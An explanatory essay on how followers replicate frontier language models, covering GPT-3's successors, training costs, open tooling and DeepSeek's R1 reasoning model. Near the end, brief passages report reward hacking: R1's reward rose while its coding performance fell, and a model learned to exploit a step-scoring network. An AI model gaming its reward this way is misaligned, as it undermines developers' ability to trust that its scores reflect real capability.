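# Replicating a frontier language model versus advancing the state of the art

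## What separates replicating a model from advancing the state of the art

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then adapted to answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks. Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time, and a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. Once one company has shown that a model can do something new, others usually achieve it too, in less time and for less money than the first.

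Replication means building a system that matches capabilities another developer has already shown, whether or not the method is the same. A frontier advance means producing a capability that no existing system has. The first developer to reach a capability is the leader, a developer that reaches it later is a follower, and the time between them is the lag. How much easier the follower's job is affects both commercial competition and policy. A rule that halts the leading developers achieves less if followers can match them cheaply and quietly, and more if followers would have to do original research to make progress.

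### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides building a model into stages. Developers first collect text and other data, remove duplicates and junk, and choose the mix. In pre-training, the model processes up to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts each next one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network, to reduce the error. For leading models, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model in post-training. Staff supply worked examples for it to imitate, and in reinforcement learning a scoring procedure rewards good outputs. Reinforcement learning works especially well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answer. Finally, the developer connects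 the model to filters, web search and a user interface, and releases it.

Most companies disclose little about any of this, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the data, code, intermediate versions and training logs of its *Olmo 3* family of models along with the finished weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Pre-training the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 9.5 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024 of them. Two short further stages, one heavy on mathematics and code and one on long documents, added two or three days, and post-training added about nine. In total, training took about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

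Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and estimate it as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. This gives roughly 10²⁴ FLOP for Olmo 3's main pre-training run, about three times the usual estimate for GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often state a developer's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same capacity.

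The $2.75 million covered training with a recipe the team already had. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the 56 days include no time for substantial new research ideas, which could have lengthened the timeline considerably. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, similarly distinguishes the final training run, which produced the released version, from the "derisking runs" before it. It estimates that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, a total that also includes experiments, failed runs and data generation.

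The experiments cost so much partly because small ones can mislead. Nobody can afford to try every idea at full size, so developers train small models and hope that the ideas rank the same way in large ones. The Olmo team found that small models could score no better than chance on some tasks, and that on others the differences between two data mixes were lost in noise. To address this, they built a test suite that groups similar tasks, uses substitute measures on which small models do differ, and leaves out the noisiest tests. Later developers can download the suite instead of working out these fixes themselves.

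Ben Cottier's *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models* lists four inputs to developing these models: compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent. Compute limits how large a model a developer can train and how many experiments it can run first. Data limits what the model can learn, and algorithms affect how much capability the developer gets from each FLOP. Staff decide which experiments to run and work out why a training run on a thousand chips has gone wrong. Some of what they contribute is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people learn through practice or personal contact and never fully write down.

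Algorithms and data are harder to separate than the list suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released almost six years later. If methods had become ten times more efficient every year, the newer model would use its compute about a million times more efficiently, yet the two designs do not look that different. Better training data probably accounts for much of the gap. If so, a full description of a rival's architecture may be less valuable to a follower than knowledge of the rival's training data.

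### Copying weights, matching capabilities, rediscovering methods

People use "copying a model" for three different achievements. The first is copying the weights. This takes an afternoon with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but a closed model's weights would have to be stolen. The copier gets the model's full capability but learns little about how to make the next one. The second is training a new model that matches the original's capability, by any method, which is replication in the sense used above. The third is rediscovering how the leader built its model, and only this carries over directly to models that don't exist yet.

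Developers can use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, to match a capability while learning almost nothing about how the stronger model acquired it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation needs an existing teacher model and so cannot directly advance the state of the art, though it can help the teacher's capabilities spread faster. Conversely, a university group might understand a leading developer's method well but lack the chips to carry it out.

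Some researchers define replication more narrowly. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Cottier, counts a model as a replication only if it is trained from scratch with an identical architecture and scores within 2% of the original, a threshold Cottier admits is somewhat arbitrary. Cottier classifies a rival model with a different design and better scores as "incremental research" instead. The broad definition is the useful one for determining who ends up with a capability, but it depends on what "matches" means. Developers mostly demonstrate a match on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and a follower can tune a model to a benchmark without achieving the general ability that the leader's score reflected.

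### What the follower knows

A follower starts with information the leader lacked. It knows the goal can be reached, an advantage called the proof-of-concept effect. This helps with budgets as much as with science, because a manager who has seen a rival's result can justify spending that would have looked reckless a month earlier. The follower usually also has some idea of which approach worked, from a paper, a product announcement, the released model's behaviour or a former employee. It has a score to aim for, so it can tell whether a half-trained model is on course. It can also look for software and datasets that other groups have published in the meantime.

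Vague hints about a model's design can be enough to replicate much of its performance. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its unveiling by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold. The team knew some high-level facts about the design, such as the broad type of network and the kind of input it took, but not the detailed architecture or the training procedure, which DeepMind published on the same day that RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used perhaps half the training compute. The details DeepMind had withheld may well explain the ten-point gap.

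### A toy search

Hints about which ideas work can save a follower money. Suppose there are twenty plausible ideas for reaching some capability, each costs $10 million to test, and exactly one works. A leader with no clue which one it is tests them in random order. The working idea is equally likely to be in any position from 1 to 20, so the leader expects to run (20 + 1)/2 = 10.5 tests, at a cost of $105 million. A follower who can narrow the field to four expects to run (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 tests, at a cost of $25 million.

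This understates the difference, because the leader could not know that any of the twenty ideas would work. If the odds were even, the leader would find the answer half the time, after spending $105 million on average, and the other half it would spend the full $200 million and find nothing. Its average outlay would be $152.5 million for a one-in-two chance, or $305 million per success. A follower who knows only that some idea on the list works would spend $105 million on average. Knowing that one works is therefore worth $200 million per success, and narrowing the list is worth a further $80 million. This knowledge is worth most when informed people doubted that any idea would work. If the leader had been 90% confident from the start, it would be worth only about $22 million.

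Other changes to the numbers reduce the follower's advantage. If its shortlist of four omits the right idea one time in five, it must then try the other sixteen, which raises its expected cost from $25 million to $45 million. If the follower's search still costs $25 million but both developers must also pay $100 million for a final training run, the totals become $205 million and $125 million, and an advantage of about four to one shrinks to less than two to one. Epoch AI makes a similar point about real models, arguing that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost when most of the spending goes on exploration. The saving is much smaller when most of the money goes on the final run.

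The toy example also assumes that a test clearly shows whether an idea works. A team without the necessary tacit knowledge can try the right idea, implement it badly, and reject it.

### Catch-up and frontier algorithmic progress

People who say that AI methods are improving quickly may mean progress in catching up or progress at the frontier. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, distinguishes the two rates. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the rate at which the training compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls. If a certain score took 10²⁵ FLOP last year and takes 10²⁴ now, that is a tenfold gain. Frontier algorithmic progress is the rate at which better methods raise the best achievable capability for a given amount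 of compute.

Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Even so, published estimates range from about threefold a year to the sixtyfold in Scher's title. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how good a model the methods of 2012 would have produced with a later decade's compute. Nobody ran that experiment, so researchers train small models with old methods at several sizes and extrapolate the trend.

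Scher gives reasons why either rate could be higher. Catch-up may be faster because a model that already has the capability can generate good training data for smaller ones, because of the proof-of-concept effect, and because the leader's methods may spread. The frontier rate may be higher if extra compute brings diminishing returns there, since each further advance would then take a vast budget without better methods, and an efficiency gain would be unusually valuable. Scher is unsure how strong this second argument is. Returns to compute clearly diminish when measured by a model's error in predicting text, but it is less clear that they diminish as steeply on practical tasks.

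The same improvement in method can help developers replicate an existing model and advance the state of the art. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which every developer, including the richest, gets more performance from the same budget. By the time a follower reaches last year's level, the leader has used the same improvement to move beyond it.

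A new method may help the leader more than a follower with less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some efficiency gains grow with compute. In its experiments, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was more efficient than an older design by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at thirty times that compute. These models are tiny by current standards, so extending the trend to frontier scale is very speculative. If the trend holds even roughly, a follower with few chips can copy a method exactly and get only part of the benefit.

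Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the same split in data on 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Below it, shared and proprietary techniques mattered much more, because they let small models reach scores that had once required big ones. This is consistent with leaders benefiting mainly from scale and followers mainly from know-how. However, the compute figures come from the weights-times-tokens formula, so they cover only the training of each model in the dataset. They leave out whatever developers spent on finding out what to train, which is the expense a follower hopes to avoid.

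*Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways a developer short of compute can compete: invent better methods faster than its rivals, reproduce their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Only inventing can take it past the frontier, though catching up first may make that easier. The other two depend on a leader that keeps working where others can see. If the leaders stopped or hid their work, followers would still know which results are possible, and they would still have published tools and any weights already downloaded. But they would get no new hints, and they might lose access to the strongest models' outputs. A secret developer, one that hides its work from regulators or treaty inspectors, could then keep copying up to the last public result but would have to fund its own research beyond it. How far it got would depend on which of the savings from following are large, and which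 of them remain when there is no visible leader.

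## How other developers matched GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published on 28 May 2020, described in detail the model's architecture, training procedure and hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). OpenAI had published its scaling laws that January, giving formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. These already implied that a much larger version of GPT-2 would predict text better. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, its training data or the software that divided the training among many chips. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an API, an online service that returned the model's outputs.

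OpenAI also tried to keep the news quiet. Cottier, whose study for Rethink Priorities is the main source for what followed, estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier. An OpenAI employee later said the company held it back partly out of concern about speeding up work on more general AI. The researchers tried to avoid hype in the paper, and OpenAI skipped its usual blog post. This worked for about six weeks. In mid-July, people with API access began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software, and within two weeks Google searches for GPT-3 rose from 1–2% of their peak to the peak itself.

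### The models that followed

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the study and consulted some 30 experts. The survey covers public models up to September 2022 that resemble GPT-3 in design and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Thirteen models qualify, including GPT-3. The dates below are mostly Cottier's estimates of when training finished, which was often months before the announcement. DeepMind, for example, announced Gopher a year after training it.

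| Model | Developer | Training finished | Weights, with compute or cost where known | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | about October 2019 | 175 billion; 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP; $12 million for the final run | |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | 280 billion; 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | better |
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | about May 2021 | 204 billion; perhaps 5 × 10²³ FLOP | possibly equal |
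| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | about June 2021 | 178 billion | similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | about July 2021 | 530 billion | better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | about July 2021 | 245 billion; 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | probably equal, in Chinese |
| LaMDA-PT | Google | by September 2021 | 137 billion | probably worse |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with a state-backed laboratory | about September 2021 | 260 billion | probably equal, in Chinese |
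| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | 540 billion | better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | 175 billion; $1.7 million for the final run | similar on benchmarks |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | by March 2022 | 70 billion; about the same compute as Gopher | better |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration led by the company Hugging Face | July 2022 | 176 billion; $3.4 million compute grant | similar on benchmarks |
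| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, with the start-up Zhipu AI | by August 2022 | 130 billion | probably better |

Of these, only OPT-175B was a deliberate copy. Cottier classifies the nine models announced before it as incremental research. Gopher and PaLM were much larger than GPT-3, Jurassic-1-Jumbo used a different token vocabulary, and the Korean and Chinese models were built for other languages. A company able to copy GPT-3 usually had more reason to build a model that was more useful to its own customers or novel enough to publish.

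For this reason, the 23 months between GPT-3's publication and Meta's copy are a poor measure of how long copying takes. DeepMind had a better model after seven months, but it had started work on larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, so seven months is not a reliable measure either. Naver may have begun training as early as October 2020, and a cluster of models followed from the middle of 2021. About a year is a better estimate of the lag for a well-funded company that started after seeing GPT-3.

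Some attempts to match GPT-3 fell short. PanGu-alpha, from Huawei and several Chinese research institutions, had more weights than GPT-3 by about October 2020, but its developers trained it on roughly 40 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. Cottier is 90% confident that it was clearly worse than GPT-3, but can't tell whether the team ran out of time or money or hit a technical problem it could not solve. EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers, began in July 2020 with the goal of making a free copy of GPT-3, as its members recall in *EleutherAI* (2022). In February 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion weights, took between a sixth and a third of GPT-3's compute, and performed significantly worse. The Russian bank Sber and a Japanese hobbyist built even smaller models.

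Even Meta's success is doubtful. OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which just met Cottier's threshold for a replication, but people who used both models complained that OPT was much worse in practice. Cottier accepted the criticism in early 2023, adding that a new study would probably not count OPT as a successful replication and that BLOOM was also very likely well below GPT-3. On that view, no deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3 succeeded in two years, although at least four models had surpassed it.

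### What DeepMind and Google lacked

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, the engineers and the means of collecting data. According to Rethink Priorities, uncertainty about how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, and how predictably such models improved with scale, held them back. DeepMind was closer to recognizing this potential. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that work on scaling language models began soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that labs like Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but perhaps not the inclination.

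Cottier estimated how early GPT-3 came by asking when observers would have expected a model trained with that much compute. Extending the average trends in training compute gave June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3's actual date. However, the largest models often used ten times as much compute as the trend, and allowing for this gave July 2020, only two months after. Cottier took a third estimate, of a year, from one researcher's offhand remark. Weighted at 30%, 50% and 20%, the three estimates average 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17. The interval looks too narrow, since two of the three estimates fall outside it. Cottier says it ignores correlations between the estimates and should probably be wider.

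Cottier then estimated that GPT-3's existence brought forward the work at DeepMind and Google by six months. This was lower than the previous figure because Turc had not found the results surprising and interest in language models had been growing at the top labs since 2018. The interval is wide, at 1 to 18 months, because Cottier knew almost nothing about either lab's plans. The paper, the publicity in July, or inside knowledge before either could have prompted the labs to act sooner.

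The six-month figure is mostly judgement, but it is one of the few attempts to estimate the proof-of-concept effect in a real case. If it is about right, seeing GPT-3 saved months rather than years for a developer that already had everything else it needed.

### Compute and engineers

Most other developers still faced obstacles after GPT-3 had been demonstrated. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) ranks access to compute as the largest and engineering expertise as the second. The ability to discover new algorithms mattered less, because building such a model no longer required a major discovery after the GPT-3 paper. Every team that succeeded had roughly $1–10 million to spend on compute. For an average project, Cottier estimates that total compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (90% interval 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as gathering the raw text (7 to 97).

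The comparison with salaries probably understates the second obstacle, as Cottier acknowledges, because it covers only the cost of existing teams and leaves out groups that could not assemble one. Researchers told Cottier that universities struggled to hire engineers who could spread a training run over many machines and diagnose its failures, which was a different skill from designing a model. Only AI labs with teams of ten or more people had built a model of this kind, with the possible exception of BLOOM, which drew on many volunteers.

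Skilled staff also reduce the compute bill, and Cottier offers a simple formula for how much. At 2022 rental prices for Nvidia's A100 chip, GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP would have cost about $0.8 million if the chips had run at full speed throughout. The actual compute budget is then

budget = $0.8 million × K × P / U

where U is the fraction of the chips' top speed that the team achieves, K is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run, and P is the fraction of the rental price that the team pays. A leading lab with its own chips might manage U = 0.5, K = 2 and P = 0.3, for a budget of just under $1 million. A less experienced team on a one-year rental contract might have U = 0.3, K = 5 and P = 0.63, and would need about $8.6 million.

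Allowing for more uncertainty, Rethink Priorities estimates a cost of about $2 million ($0.5–5 million) for the best three to seven labs, and about $10 million ($3–30 million) for four people with two years' combined experience of training models with at least a billion weights. Not all of this gap is due to skill, because P mostly reflects who owns a data centre. If both teams in the worked example paid the same price for their chips, the weaker team would need about four times the stronger team's budget, rather than nearly nine times.

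### The diffusion cascade

OpenAI never released GPT-3's training software, so other developers had to find or write their own. In what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade, developers published tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, each supplying part of what was missing, until groups that could not have built such a model in 2020 could attempt one.

A model the size of GPT-3 was too large to fit on one chip. At two bytes each, 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes. The V100 chips that OpenAI used held 32 gigabytes, and the later A100 held at most 80. Training also needs memory for intermediate results. Engineers therefore have to combine several ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, copies of the model process different batches of text and combine their updates. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within a single layer across several chips, while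 pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips and passes results between them. A bad combination leaves expensive chips idle while others finish their calculations.

Nvidia had released code for part of this in September 2019, in a package called Megatron-LM that came out of its work on an 8-billion-weight model based on GPT-2. In April 2021 a further paper and a new version of the code showed how to combine all three kinds of parallelism on thousands of chips. Nvidia gave the code away but kept the weights of its own model, which made commercial sense because it sells chips to people who train models. Microsoft released a companion tool called DeepSpeed.

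AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience built on both packages, and Meta used Megatron-LM. Sid Black, who did the most work on GPT-NeoX-20B, found the tools frustrating and slow to extend, but said that Megatron-LM was "really fast" and that he was glad to have it. Cottier rates open software of this kind as the most important driver of the cascade, followed by the details that accumulated across developers' papers.

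Data spread in the same way. EleutherAI's volunteers, working without funding, assembled a large public collection of text called the Pile as part of a failed attempt to replicate GPT-3. Meta later used part of it to train its own replication, OPT-175B.

None of this paid for chips, and the smaller groups relied on sponsors. EleutherAI first used free chips from a Google research programme, but these were not enough for a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, then a young cloud-computing company, provided more for free because it wanted someone to test its hardware and find out what training large models required. EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion weights because of CoreWeave's budget and a shortage of chips. Black thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill to build a full-size model and lacked only the compute. Cottier thinks this estimate is too high because the team never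 faced the problems that appear at full size, but still puts the chance above 20%. French state research agencies paid for BLOOM's training on a public supercomputer.

Published software helped weaker groups much more than strong ones. Rethink Priorities estimates that the lack of open training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months (one to six months) and OPT-175B by two weeks (one to six weeks). Google, DeepMind and OpenAI had equivalent private code, and Cottier is 90% confident that code published a year or more after a model speeds up the top developers by a month at most. So the cascade increased the number of developers near GPT-3's level but did little to help those trying to surpass it.

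### Meta's copy

Meta's core team of 11 finished its model in 78 days, including 33 days of training. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 took 92 days and 25 people. Meta knew the architecture, the size and most of the settings in advance, and had money and experienced engineers.

Much still went wrong, and Meta published a logbook recording it. The team trained on 992 A100 chips. In about two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers replaced more than 100 machines. At times the model's error also shot up instead of falling. The engineers could usually recover by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate. At one point they tried a simpler optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), saw progress stall, and switched back. A paper that described only GPT-3's finished recipe would not have prevented these problems,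 and any team training a model of that size for the first time would have met similar ones.

Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of the $12 million that Cottier estimates for GPT-3's. Most of the difference comes from better hardware rather than from copying, and OpenAI could have had much of the same saving by waiting two years. Meta trained on A100s, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work as OpenAI's V100s and rented for a similar price. Meta also reported using 47% of its chips' top speed, compared with a reported 21% for GPT-3.

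Cottier estimated total compute costs of $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B by multiplying the cost of each final run by about three (range two to five). That factor was based on intuition and one expert's opinion, not spending records. Because Cottier used the same factor for both models, the estimates can't show how much Meta saved on experiments by following OpenAI.

EleutherAI did report that about a third of its compute for GPT-NeoX-20B went on preliminary work and two thirds on the final run. The final run's share was far higher than the tenth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's final runs in 2024, although OpenAI's total covered research for many models. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that such a high share was exceptional. The group had already trained several smaller models, had questioned researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic,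 and "probably got a bit lucky".

The group also based its hyperparameters on GPT-3's, because it lacked the resources to search for its own. Cottier thinks this shortened the project by two weeks to a month, and that publishing every hyperparameter saves a developer replicating the model about 8% of total compute (1% to 20%). That saving is useful but small compared with the effect of newer chips.

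### What GPT-3 would cost now

Later research made GPT-3 cheaper to match than to repeat. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper gave a new formula for a model's error in predicting text, with N for the number of weights and D for the number of training tokens:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is error that no amount of scaling removes. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, so GPT-3 was limited more by its data than by its size. Cottier used the formula to find the model that needs the least compute for the same predicted error, and got 15 billion weights trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took. The smaller model is also far easier to fit on a few chips, which reduces the engineering difficulty as well as the cost. The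 match is approximate, because equal error in predicting text does not guarantee equal performance on every task.

The Allen Institute's accounts for Olmo 3 allow a rough estimate of the cost of matching GPT-3 in 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, Olmo 3's main pre-training run cost about $1.95 million for roughly 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same cost per FLOP, GPT-3's original compute would cost about $570,000 and the Chinchilla-style recipe a little under $200,000, compared with $12 million for OpenAI's run. The two 2025 estimates exclude staff and experiments. They also assume training data no better than GPT-3's, though a developer in 2025 could download better data for free.

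## OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed it

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. o1 is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it generates a long chain of thought, or text that works through the problem. This made it much better than earlier models at mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI published far less about o1 than the detailed paper that was available to the developers who matched GPT-3. Other developers released reasoning models within months, although OpenAI had not explained how to build one.

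### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributed o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. One chart showed accuracy rising as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and another showed it rising as the finished model used more compute on each question.

The post also gave rivals scores to aim for. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for top American high school mathematics students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems in a single attempt and o1 solved 74.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1 scored 77.3%. On the programming-contest site Codeforces, o1 earned a rating of 1,673, compared with 808 for GPT-4o. OpenAI also published a few chains of thought from an early version of o1 that showed the model correcting mistakes,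 splitting hard steps into easier ones and changing approach when one failed.

OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, the training questions, how answers were scored, the size of the model or the compute. Users of o1 saw only a summary of each chain of thought. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the full text, including "competitive advantage".

A rival therefore knew what kind of training had worked, but the description fit several quite different methods. OpenAI might have rewarded every correct reasoning step, searched a tree of possible next steps, or rewarded only the final answer.

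### The first followers

The Chinese company Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, in November 2024, and Google released an experimental one in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, with a paper on the method. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced its model Kimi k1.5 the same day. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed in February.

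R1 appeared a little over four months after o1's announcement. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true lag longer. Release dates can also exaggerate how long a follower took. Epoch reports hearsay that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after o1's announcement. If that is right, Anthropic had a working version five months before customers could use one.

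### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from its own V3-Base, a general model that had only been pre-trained. V3-Base has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions to hard problems. It solved 15.6% of AIME problems before reinforcement learning, which could then make the good solutions more frequent.

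The team collected questions whose answers a program can check: about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. For mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it ran the model's solution on tests. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

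A further reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between two markers, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to score outputs in this stage because of reward hacking, in which training finds outputs that score well without being good. They saw this happen when they used a neural network to score helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces fell.

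To turn rewards into changes in the weights, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. Each answer then gets an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If six of the eight were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.58, and each wrong one −1.73. Rare successes on hard questions therefore have a large effect, as do rare failures on easy ones. If all eight answers are right, or all wrong, their rewards are the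 same and the model learns nothing from comparing them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant of GRPO that discards such groups.

Training then adjusts the weights to raise the average, over the group, of

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

Here ρ_i is the updated model's probability of writing answer i, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε set at 0.2 for illustration, a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73 can contribute at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so raising that answer's probability by more than 20% adds nothing to its contribution. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy periodically because thousands of training steps can move a model far from its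 starting point.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right result, the whole sequence becomes more likely, including the correction.

The usual alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. This takes a lot of memory and compute, and the prediction is hard to make when the model may later reverse its reasoning. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In a test on a 16-billion-weight model, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well once Guo and colleagues tuned that setting. GRPO therefore took less memory and compute and was easier to use, but it was probably not essential to the result.

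### R1-Zero and the later stages

DeepSeek first applied this training directly to V3-Base, without any worked examples of reasoning, to produce R1-Zero. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the first version of the paper, and to 77.9% according to the revised version. The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the team had set no target for their length. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, but its use jumped after about 8,000 steps.

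R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between Chinese and English, so DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

1. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought. They had taken correct ones from R1-Zero and used human annotators and another DeepSeek model to rewrite them.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
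3. They had the resulting model write many solutions, kept the correct ones and added examples of writing, translation and other tasks. They then fine-tuned the base model again on the full set of about 800,000 examples.
4. They ran a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks of all kinds, this time including neural networks as judges of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) suggests that DeepSeek could use such judges in the final stage only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. Even then, the team limited training with these judges to hundreds of steps.

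Making R1 readable initially weakened it somewhat. After the first stage, it scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. The later stages raised its score to 74.0%, 78.1% and finally 79.8%. The table compares R1 and R1-Zero with V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base with ordinary post-training, and with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
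|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SimpleQA, recall of obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
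| IF-Eval, following instructions on format | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% | not given |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty using o1 from mainland China. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, where programs can check answers. It was far behind o1 at recalling facts, which depends more on what a model learned in pre-training. The first round of reinforcement learning brought the score on the AIME mathematics exam close to o1's, but matching o1 at programming also required the later training stages.

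A follower might also match a published score because the test questions leaked into its training data. Guo and colleagues removed text that overlapped with the tests, but concede this would not catch paraphrases. They therefore tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, so the match in mathematics was mostly real.

### What DeepSeek tried without success

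After OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek still had to search for a way to train a reasoning model. One method it tried was a process reward model, a network trained to score each step of the reasoning. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a given step was correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labelling was too slow to scale up. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scoring network. Process reward models helped pick the best of several finished answers, but not by enough to justify the extra compute in training.

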